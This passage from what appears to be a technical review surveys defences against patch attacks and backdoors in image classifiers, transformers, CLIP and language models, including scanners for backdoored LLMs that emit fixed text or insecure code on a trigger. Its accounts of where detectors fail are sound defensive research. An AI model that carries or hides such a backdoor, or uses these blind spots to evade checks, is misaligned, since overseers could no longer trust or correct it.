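To check the condition, the defender needs a clean image and its true label. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that pass, which is a lower bound on accuracy under attack for those images. In 2021, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The guarantee does not establish whether the answer on a new image is right. To address this, *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images that the system receives in use, which may already contain a patch.

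Later papers disagree on which masking defence is best. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still ranks PatchCleanser first for classifiers that return one label, while *MRCert* ranks *PatchCURE* (2023) first. PatchCURE can apply the two rounds of masking to a feature map inside the network instead of to the image. This saves time because the early layers run only once, but each feature they produce must depend on only a small area of the image, so that the patch affects only one part of the feature map.

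### When the mask hides the evidence

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that road signs are a hard case for masking. Only the digits in the middle distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign, and a single mask can hide them. In the paper's small network, one mask at the border caused an error rate of about 3%, but a mask over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. PatchCleanser couldn't certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

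To address this, they trained the network on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 German traffic signs, for patches covering 2.4% of the image.

| Network | Training | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
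| Small network | with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Normally trained networks performed slightly worse under attack with PatchCleanser than with no defence, but it helped networks trained with masks. The patches in this test targeted the undefended network, so an attacker who designs a patch against the defence might do better. The certified figure already accounts for such an attacker.

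Certifying one of these signs takes 666 classifications, 36 with a single mask and 630 with two different masks. In use, a clean image often needs only the first 36. Chen and colleagues measured 5.56 milliseconds for one ImageNet classification. At that speed, 36 in a row would take 0.2 seconds and 666 would take 3.7 seconds, although a system can process many copies at once.

### Whether the guarantee covers a backdoored model

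Xiang and colleagues wrote their proof for attacks on a finished model, but it holds for any classifier, however it was trained. The proof relies only on the network's predictions for copies of the image in which a mask hides the patch, and those copies contain no trace of the trigger. So if a backdoored network classifies a clean stop sign correctly under every pair of masks, no sticker within the size limit, including the attacker's trigger, can change PatchCleanser's prediction for that sign.

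The defender has to run the check on the backdoored network itself, using clean images with trustworthy labels. A supplier's certified accuracy for another copy of the model does not apply to this one. An attacker who controls training could make the network fail the check, but the defender would then see a low certified accuracy rather than a false assurance. The masks could also activate the backdoor by accident. If the trigger and the masks are all black squares, the network may give the target class for every masked copy, and few images outside that class will pass.

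The size limit also applies to backdoor triggers. The largest square triggers in the 2023 comparison of backdoored networks covered 0.64% of the image, so masks designed for a 2% patch would easily cover them. Two stickers far apart would require more mask combinations, which Xiang and colleagues also considered. The guarantee does not extend to a faint pattern spread over the whole image, because a mask that hid the pattern would hide the rest of the image too.

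## Checking the training data and the model before use

A defender can look for a backdoor before any triggered image arrives. With no suspect region to cut out and test, the defender has to search for a pattern that would act as a trigger, or for traces the trigger left in the training data or the network's weights.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats a trigger as a shortcut between classes. In a clean network, a pattern that turns every dog, ship and truck into an "airplane" has to be large, because it must outweigh many different objects. If an attacker has planted a small trigger for "airplane", a pattern of the trigger's size is enough. Let δ_i be the size of the smallest pattern that sends images from all other classes to class i, and |T| the size of the trigger. If t is the target class, then

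δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every other class i

The first part holds because the trigger, being universal, is itself one pattern that works. The second part assumes the trigger is small.

To estimate these sizes, Neural Cleanse takes each class i in turn and uses gradient descent to find the mask m and pattern d that minimise

Σ ℓ(i, f((1 − m) · x + m · d)) + λ|m|

The sum runs over the defender's clean images x, f is the network, and the loss ℓ is small when the network outputs i. The term |m| is the total of the mask's values, so it penalises large patterns. During the search, the algorithm keeps the network fixed and adjusts the weight λ so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

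The result is one mask size per class. Neural Cleanse then measures how far each size is from the rest:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

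In an invented example, the search gives these sizes for a network with ten classes.

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | 48 | 4.6 |
| Cat | 48 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 52 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Bird | 54 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Deer | 58 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Frog | 62 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Horse | 64 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Car | 66 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Ship | 70 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Truck | 75 | 15 | 1.4 |

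The median size is 60, halfway between 58 and 62. The median of the distances is 7, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 7 = 10.4, and the index for "airplane" is 48/10.4 = 4.6. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the index would be only about 2.6, because the unusual value inflates the standard deviation.

### Why the trigger has to be small and universal

In the example, Neural Cleanse flags only masks smaller than 60 − 2 × 10.4, or about 39. If the attacker used a larger trigger and the smallest working pattern had a size of 45, the model would pass as clean. Wang and colleagues found this limit in 2019 by enlarging a white square on German traffic signs. Once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, its mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits but 39% for a face network with 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues explain that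 clean classes tend to need larger patterns when a model has more classes, so a larger trigger can still produce an unusually small mask.

A trigger that works only on stop signs is also hard to find this way. The search looks for a pattern that moves images from every class into the target class, but the backdoor makes this easier for only one class. The remedy is to run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. This worked on a digit network in 2019, but it increases the number of searches from 10 to 90 for a model with 10 classes, and from 43 to 1,806 for one with 43.

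The method also assumes that most classes are clean. In the 2019 traffic-sign tests, it became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers, because small masks were no longer unusual.

### How well Neural Cleanse has held up

In tests by Wang and colleagues in 2019, all six compromised networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. Their method also flagged 23 harmless classes among the 1,283 in one compromised face network. A full search of that network took 5.2 hours. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early and completing it only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of others.

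The threshold of 2 can produce many false alarms. If clean mask sizes were normally distributed, each class would have a 2.3% chance of crossing it, and a clean ten-class model would have about a 21% chance of a false alarm. Real mask sizes may not follow that distribution, and later studies measured different rates. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) reported no false alarms from Neural Cleanse on 65 clean models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 13.8% on 210 clean models, even with thresholds adjusted for each type of network.

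A class with an unusually distinctive natural feature can cause false alarms. For example, adding an airplane's wings to almost any picture may be enough to make the network classify it as an airplane, so the search finds a small pattern even though nobody planted one. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) still describes this as a problem for detectors that inspect finished models.

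The 2026 tests also showed how much Neural Cleanse's success depends on the type of trigger. It found all 20 compromised digit networks, which had patch triggers. On three other datasets, where most of the attacks used faint, warped or changing patterns, it found between 53% and 70% of the compromised networks.

### Starting from a universal perturbation

Xu and colleagues argued in 2023 that Neural Cleanse starts its search from a random pattern and may settle on a natural feature of the class instead of the trigger. Their method, Universal Soldier, starts from a universal perturbation, a single set of pixel changes that fools a network on many different images.

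The method builds one perturbation for each class. It goes through a few hundred clean images and applies the current perturbation to each. If the model does not yet assign the perturbed image to the chosen class, the method finds the smallest extra change that makes it do so and adds that change to the perturbation. It stops once the perturbation works on a set share of the images, which was 60% in the tests. A second stage splits the perturbation into a mask and a pattern, then adjusts both to keep the mask small and the altered image similar to the original.

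In a backdoored network, the perturbation for the target class can use the backdoor as a shortcut, so it is smaller than the perturbations for other classes. In one network, its size was 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the others.

The 2023 test used 240 models, 65 of them clean. The table shows how many each method judged to have a backdoor.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | Universal Soldier |
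|---|---|---|
| 65 clean | 0 | 0 |
| 100 with a 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pixel trigger, CIFAR-10 | 93 | 98 |
| 45 with a larger square, ten ImageNet classes | 44 | 44 |
| 15 with a 4 × 4 trigger from a stronger attack | 11 | 14 |
| 15 with a trigger that changes with the image | 0 | 15 |

Added together, these figures show that Universal Soldier detected 171 of 175 backdoored models and Neural Cleanse detected 148. The Universal Soldier paper's conclusion gives 157 of 160, which does not match its tables. The improvement was modest for ordinary small squares, and there was none on ImageNet. The largest gain was on triggers that change from image to image, but that result is based on 15 models.

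Universal Soldier also needed less data than Neural Cleanse, using 300 CIFAR-10 images instead of the whole training set. On ImageNet, it took 267 seconds per model, while Neural Cleanse took 1,154. That comparison appears to exclude the time needed to build the first perturbation, which Xu and colleagues suggest building once and reusing for similar networks.

### Tests on withheld models

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves. Reese and colleagues describe a US programme that instead ran competing detectors on models the competitors could not see, and they call trigger reconstruction, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, arguably the most successful method.

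Two methods from the programme address its main weaknesses. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner. It works on one class at a time and chooses the next according to how small its pattern is and how fast the pattern is shrinking. The choice is partly random, so classes whose patterns shrink slowly at first can still be chosen later.

Ex-Ray reduces false alarms from natural features. It finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, meaning that swapping their activity between the classes also swaps the network's answers. It then finds the neurons through which the reconstructed pattern acts. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably imitates a natural difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as harmless.

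The programme scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model receives a more suspicious score than a random clean one. In four rounds on image classifiers in 2020 and early 2021, the best reconstruction methods scored between 0.91 and 0.93. The one result listed for a further round, in September 2022, was 0.86. These scores are good but far from perfect, and a defender who wants few false alarms would miss some backdoors.

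Object detectors, which label and locate several things in a picture, are slower to scan because the search must cover many possible positions. In a 2022 round with a ten-minute limit, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model. ODSCAN, a specialised scanner, narrowed the search to the most promising classes and positions and finished in a few hundred seconds. Its accuracy averaged 94% on 594 models from the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

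### Scanning without any images

Two detectors from May 2026 skip the search for a trigger. They examine the end of the network, where it turns its internal features into scores. In a typical final layer, the score for class i is w_i · h + b_i, where h is the list of features, w_i the weights for that class and b_i a constant called the bias. Suppose a trigger changes the features from h to h + u. For the target class t to beat another class j, the network needs

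(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · u + (b_t − b_j) > 0

The first term is the evidence in the original picture, which favours the true class. The other two terms must outweigh it on nearly every image, so training tends to strengthen the target class's weights in the direction u or raise that class's bias.

Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, checks the final layer for such changes. It computes up to 62 statistics on each class's weights and bias, including their average, spread and distance from those of other classes. It combines these into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean reference models. If the two lists differ too much, it flags the model and identifies the class with the highest score as the likely target.

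*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, which feeds random numbers into the final block in place of real features. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of features that lead to the target class, so that class should receive an unusually large share of the probability. HTell flags the model if the largest class response exceeds a threshold.

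| | DFBScanner | HTell |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | weights of the final layer | responses of the final block to random inputs |
| Time per model | 1.05 ms on an ordinary processor | 12.7 ms on a graphics processor |
| Reference models for setting it up | 1,024 | 570 |
| Backdoored models found | 97.2% of 4,320 | 99.0% of 4,850 |
| Clean models flagged | 4.2% of 382 | 2.1% of 426 |
| Found with one of eight patch triggers | 332 of 360 | 354 of 360 |

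DFBScanner's headline false positive rate is lower, at 0.95%, but it was measured on a subset with only 210 clean models. Its weaker result on patches comes almost entirely from one small network on CIFAR-10, where it found only 8 of 32 backdoors. HTell's patch test did not include that network. The detectors did about equally well on the four network types used in both tests.

Most of the attacks in both benchmarks did not use patches, so the overall detection rates mainly reflect other triggers. The two detectors need the trigger to have a strong effect on the output, but that effect does not have to come from a small region, so they cover attacks that Neural Cleanse misses because the trigger is large or spread out. Weaker backdoors are harder to find. In one test, HTell found all 48 backdoored models when attackers had poisoned 10% of the training images, but 43 when they had poisoned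 1%.

Neither detector needs images to scan a model, but setting one up takes far more work than scanning. The defender has to train reference models, many of them with backdoors, for each type of network. With its best settings, DFBScanner also needs separate reference models for each dataset. A buyer with an unusual model may lack the data and computing power for this. Yu and colleagues also tested DFBScanner without a reference set to choose its threshold, by looking for outliers within a batch of similar models. This found 51 of 54 backdoored models, but a defender with only one model can't use it.

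It is also unclear how well these results carry over to large networks. The benchmark images were at most 64 pixels wide, and Reese and colleagues report that methods based on weight statistics become much less effective on large, complex models. In a 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% used handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, both sets of small images, while only about 20% used the full ImageNet dataset. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the test conditions.

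If one model in 1,000 on a sharing platform had a backdoor, HTell would raise about 21 false alarms for each backdoored model it correctly flagged. Because HTell is fast, it would still be useful as a first filter, and a slower method such as trigger reconstruction could then check the models it flags.

### Finding the poisoned training examples

A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples. In 2023, Khaddaj and colleagues built an algorithm for this that assumes the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. It looks for examples that reinforce one another during training, as poisoned examples do.

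To measure this, they again trained 100,000 networks on random samples and recorded each one's output on every example. For each example z, they then fitted a linear model:

expected output on z ≈ sum of w_z(i) over all examples i in the training sample

The weight w_z(i) estimates how much training on example i raises the output on z. The strength of a feature is then approximately

average over z in the group of (mean weight from the group − mean weight from the rest)

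where the group contains all the examples with that feature. If another poisoned image raises the output on a poisoned image by 0.30 on average, and a clean image raises it by 0.01, the strength is 0.29. The algorithm looks for the group with the highest value.

Khaddaj and colleagues proved that an exact search would return precisely the poisoned examples if the linear models are accurate and the trigger is stronger than other features by a wide enough margin. Such a search is impractical, and the defender doesn't know how many examples to look for. The algorithm therefore starts with a random group and swaps examples in and out as long as this improves the result. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and gives each example a score based on how often it ends up in the final group. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on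 the rest.

In eight experiments on CIFAR-10 in 2023, the original networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images. After the clean-up, the range was 83% to 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. One likely reason is that the algorithm usually removed 10% of the training data, even when only 1.5% was poisoned. In those cases, at least 85% of the removed images were harmless.

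A competing method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better than the new algorithm in six of the eight experiments. In the last one, where the poisoned images kept their correct labels, it reached 71% on triggered images, compared with 85% for the new algorithm.

The researchers knew which examples were poisoned, so in the experiment where the trigger's measured strength fell to about zero, they could tell that they needed smaller training samples. A defender would have to guess the right sample size or try several. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the algorithm may remove useful examples and leave the backdoor in place. Even when the trigger is the strongest feature, training 100,000 networks is feasible only if the networks are small.

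### What to do after a positive result

The simplest response is to discard the model. Wang and colleagues point out that this may be difficult if the task is uncommon or the buyer depends on one supplier's model. Retraining from scratch requires the original data, which the buyer may not have, and would plant the backdoor again if the data still contained the poisoned examples.

The third option is to repair the model. In 2019 Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger to make the network unlearn the backdoor. They took a sample of clean training images, usually 10% of the original set, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them, and kept the correct labels. They then trained the network on this sample for one pass. The table shows the success rate of the attacker's original trigger.

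| Network | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% → 0.6% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| German traffic signs | 97.4% → 0.1% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% → 6.7% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% → 6.1% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Altered face network, square stamp | 99.9% → 3.7% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
| Altered face network, watermark | 97.6% → 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

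Unlearning the trigger took between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation of retraining from scratch. The reconstructed trigger was essential for the first four networks, which the attackers had compromised through poisoning, because training on the same clean images without it left attack success rates above 93%. For the two altered face networks, ordinary clean images were nearly enough to remove the backdoor. False alarms did little harm, since unlearning the patterns for wrongly flagged classes lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

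A repair that takes less computation is to switch off the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. In 2019 this removed the traffic-sign backdoor but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. It failed on the face network with the square stamp, where switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1% but left the original's at 87.3%. The two triggers activated the backdoor through partly different neurons, so blocking the reconstructed trigger was poor evidence that the original was blocked too.

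If several triggers lead to the same class, one round of unlearning may remove only one of them. In a 2019 test with nine square triggers in different positions, three rounds of detection and unlearning cut every trigger's success rate below 5%. A defender wouldn't know how many rounds to run. In later experiments, other patterns could still activate a backdoor after a repair that worked against the original trigger. In 2026, Reese and colleagues still described removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

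## Transformers, vision-language models and text

Researchers developed most of these defences on convolutional networks, but many newer systems use transformers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on transformers. It is therefore worth checking separately whether a small trigger still acts through concentrated influence in a transformer.

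### Attention as a saliency signal

A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, in proportions set by attention weights that add up to 1. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. An extra token called CLS gathers information from the whole image, and the network uses this token to make its prediction. Its attention weights therefore give a rough map of where in the image the network gets its information.

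*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) combines attention weights with the gradients of the predicted class's score and checks whether the resulting map finds the trigger, using the same overlap score as the earlier saliency benchmark. For convolutional networks, it uses Grad-CAM instead. The trigger is a random 30-pixel square that never appears in the training images. The defence covers the peak of the map with a black square the size of the trigger and classifies the image again.

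| Network | Overlap score | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 0.19 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.6% → 59.0% |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 0.07 | 41.8% → 42.6% | 66.7% → 55.4% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 0.04 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.9% → 63.5% |
| PatchConv (convolutional, with attention added) | 0.27 | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.3% → 76.0% |
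| ViT-Base (transformer) | 0.47 | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.0% → 76.9% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0.66 | 83.9% → 31.0% | 85.3% → 74.2% |

Two equal squares that share 64% of their area have an overlap score of 0.47, so the map for ViT-Base usually covered most of the trigger. Blocking also raised ViT-Base's accuracy on attacked images from 21% to 66%.

The convolutional results seem inconsistent with the 2020 benchmark, where Grad-CAM scored 0.59 on a ResNet50. The difference is probably due to the attack, because the benchmark's networks had seen the trigger during training, and a hidden trigger may leave a weaker mark on the map. Grad-CAM itself is probably not the cause, since two other saliency methods did no better on ResNet18. The table is therefore good evidence that attention-based maps can find a trigger, but weaker evidence that convolutional networks make one hard to find.

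The defender needs to know roughly how large the trigger is, although most blocks between 10 and 70 pixels wide helped ViT-Base. The conference version, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), again found that blocking greatly reduces attack success on transformers.

### Dropping squares at random

A defender can also detect triggers without a map. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Khoa Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) deleted random squares from an image many times and counted how often the label changed. (Bao Gia Doan, who led the work on Februus, is a different person.) They treated an unusually unstable prediction as a sign of attack, whereas STRIP treats an unusually stable one as the sign. An object covers many squares and survives the loss of a few, but a small trigger can be deleted completely. If each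 trial deletes 6 of 64 squares, a trigger inside one square has an 86% chance of being deleted at least once in 20 trials.

In 2022 tests on a vision transformer, this method caught 90% to 96% of patch attacks across three datasets. It flagged 0.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 1.2% of clean traffic signs, but 35% of clean TinyImageNet images. The paper's text gives "less than 3%", which is true only of the first two datasets. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on other attacks and found that it caught 87% to 91% of attacked images and flagged 18% to 27% of clean ones.

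### When all the heads look at the same place

On a clean image, different attention heads tend to draw on different regions. Huang and colleagues found that a patch trigger pulls nearly all of them to one spot. Their detector, DetectViT, measures this with the cosine similarity between the attention weights a and b of two heads:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

DetectViT compares how a transformer's attention heads weight the parts of an image. For example, if a clean image has four squares, one head's weights might be 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another's 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Their cosine similarity is 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. If a sticker in the last square changes the first head's weights to 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8, and the second's to 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.8, the similarity rises to 0.996. DetectViT averages this similarity over all pairs of heads in each layer and uses the highest layer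 average as the image's consistency score. A second score compares the entropy of the heads' weights to measure how unevenly concentrated the heads are. DetectViT flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above the average for a small set of clean images, which can come from another dataset.

The table shows the share of attacked images caught, followed by the share of clean images flagged.

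| Attack and model | Trigger | Consistency score alone | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT, on the classifier DeiT | patch | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 1.6% |
| TrojViT, on DeiT | several patches | 90.4% / 4.2% | 90.8% / 5.9% |
| BadCLIP, on CLIP | patch | 100% / 0.02% | 100% / 0.2% |
| BadVision, on the captioning model LLaVA | faint, over the whole image | 0% / 0% | 96% / 3.0% |

The first score tests for concentration, and it completely separates the patch triggers from the spread-out one. Part of that success comes from the choice of attacks, because BadViT optimises its trigger to attract attention. Subramanya and colleagues' random squares are better evidence that ordinary patches also attract attention. TrojViT puts the backdoor in the final classification step, so its patches attract attention in an image encoder that nobody has altered. DetectViT might therefore catch adversarial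 patches as well.

The false positive rate depends on the clean images used to set the thresholds. For BadCLIP it was 0.2% with 128 wildlife photographs but 8.5% with 128 food photographs. The test took 12 to 23 milliseconds per image, including classification. It needs a CLS token, which some vision transformers lack.

Karayalçin and colleagues traced how a trigger's effect travels through the layers. They took the backdoor direction, which is the average change a trigger makes to internal activity, and added it to the internal activity for clean images. For fixed triggers, adding it to all the tokens produced the target class from the earliest layers onwards. Adding it to the CLS token alone had little effect until later layers, where the effect rose sharply within two or three layers. This suggests that the evidence starts in the squares the trigger covers and later moves to CLS. It also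 fits Huang and colleagues' finding that their scores usually peak in the deeper layers.

### Images matched with captions

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each produces an embedding, a list of numbers, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. An attacker can backdoor CLIP so that adding a trigger to any image moves its embedding towards that of the attacker's chosen caption.

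CLIPGuard, the defence in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), looks for the part of the image responsible for that movement. It masks each cell of a grid in turn and measures how far the embedding shifts:

Δᵢ = ‖eᵢ − e₀‖

Here e₀ is the embedding of the original image and eᵢ is the embedding with cell i masked. CLIPGuard then segments only the most sensitive cells and inpaints each segment. It keeps the inpainting if the change shifts the embedding far enough and makes the image a worse match for its top captions.

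The table gives results on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and on ten ImageNet classes.

| Trigger | STL-10, attack success | STL-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet subset, attack success | ImageNet subset, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 98.2% → 2.9% | 91.1% → 86.3% | 93.2% → 4.1% | 61.6% → 57.3% |
| Physical object | 99.5% → 2.7% | 89.3% → 83.1% | 99.8% → 4.6% | 57.6% → 52.4% |
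| Words written in the image | 95.3% → 5.0% | 89.3% → 86.0% | 95.6% → 3.1% | 56.9% → 53.6% |
| Faint overlay on the whole image | 97.3% → 6.2% | 90.6% → 84.3% | 99.4% → 5.9% | 57.7% → 57.6% |

The results for patches are as expected if a patch's influence is concentrated. The last row is harder to explain, because repairing a few regions should leave most of an overlay in place. Perhaps these triggers are fragile, and disturbing any large part of the image weakens them. Even without the defence, accuracy on the ImageNet subset is surprisingly low for ten classes that are easy to tell apart, so these figures may not carry over to a more accurate model.

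With an 8 × 8 grid, CLIPGuard took 0.16 seconds per STL-10 image and 0.95 seconds per ImageNet image. Segmenting the whole image took 3 and 8 seconds, respectively. A 4 × 4 grid was faster, but 10.9% of attacks on ImageNet still worked. Like TRIM, CLIPGuard never tests a region on other images, which may explain why it lowers clean accuracy on STL-10 by several points.

Some users adapt CLIP by tuning only the prompts that go into its text encoder. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) explains that a backdoor planted this way changes the caption embeddings but leaves the image embedding largely unchanged. CLIPGuard's first step would then have little to measure. *CLIP-Inspector* instead checks the model beforehand by reconstructing a trigger for each class.

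### Removing one word at a time

In text, the counterpart of a sticker is a short run of words that has the same effect in many different sentences. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes early examples, which used a fixed sentence or a rare string such as "cf".

ONION, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for words that don't belong. It uses a separate language model to measure perplexity, or how surprising a text is. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 60 equally likely ones. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) gives ONION's suspicion score for word i as

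fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ the perplexity without that word. ONION deletes words whose score exceeds a threshold.

In an invented example, a film-review classifier has a backdoor that makes it answer "positive" whenever "cf" appears. The input "The film cf was slow and dull" has a perplexity of 420.

| Word removed | Perplexity | Suspicion score | Confidence in "positive" |
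|---|---|---|---|
| none | 420 | – | 98% |
| The | 450 | −30 | 98% |
| film | 510 | −90 | 97% |
| cf | 60 | 360 | 3% |
| was | 470 | −50 | 98% |
| slow | 400 | 20 | 99% |
| and | 440 | −20 | 98% |
| dull | 390 | 30 | 99% |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf", and the classifier then gives the right answer. The last column is the text equivalent of covering part of an image, and here it identifies the same word. The two tests can disagree because ONION measures how odd a word is, which is only indirect evidence that the word is salient. An unusual surname might get a high suspicion score without affecting the classifier, and a trigger made of ordinary words could control the answer despite a low score.

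ONION is also less effective when a sentence contains more than one trigger word. *BadPre* (2021) found that ONION restored accuracy almost fully against a single trigger word but missed most sentences with two. Removing either trigger word leaves the other in place, so the sentence still reads oddly.

*WeDef* (2022) describes two defences that directly measure a word's influence on the prediction. One removes a suspicious word and checks whether the prediction changes. The other, from 2020, transplants a word into 100 harmless samples and treats it as a trigger if more than 90% of the predictions become wrong. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) instead scores each word by combining its attention and gradients. It cites a 2022 study of the language model BERT in which the trigger dominated attention across many heads, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

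### Scanning language models for triggers

Testing every possible trigger is impractical in a large language model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) already allows about a billion two-token sequences. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, narrow the search by using the model's memory of its training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

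1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It extracts strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger: unusual attention, low entropy in the output, and a large departure from the model's normal answer.
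4. It tries the ten best candidates on a set of prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The last step is again a transplantation test. The attention pattern differs from the one in images because the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the tokens of the prompt that follows barely attend to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. A detector that relies on the rest of the input attending to the trigger would miss it.

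The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner often didn't need to reconstruct the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and has not been tried on models that also take images.

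The first step can fail if the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the memorisation premise with simpler sampling, not the whole scanner.

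### Where the parallel with images breaks

Deleting a word can change the meaning of the words around it, whereas covering a patch of sky leaves the rest of a photograph unchanged. For example, removing "not" from "The film was not dull" turns a favourable comment into an unfavourable one. A removal test would find that "not" has a strong, concentrated influence, even though it isn't a planted trigger. Inserting the word into other reviews helps to distinguish it from a trigger, because "not" makes some reviews more positive and others more negative, while a trigger always pushes the classification towards the target class.

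Trigger position seems to matter less in text than it can in images. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that moving the trigger within a prompt had minimal effect on backdoored language models, and that other words could activate the same backdoors. Both findings make a transplantation test easier to run, provided the trigger is a piece of text that can be transplanted. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists writing style and sentence structure among the possible triggers, and neither is contained in a single word. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

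Attention can also reveal a trigger without causing the behaviour it sets off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models in which a trigger switched the language of the reply. Features in the attention layers identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching those features off rarely stopped the behaviour. Switching off some features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, did stop it. The attention features would be enough for a defender who only wants to flag suspicious inputs, but disabling the backdoor requires testing whether removing a feature changes the output, as Subramanya and colleagues did for images by covering the highlighted square.

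## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

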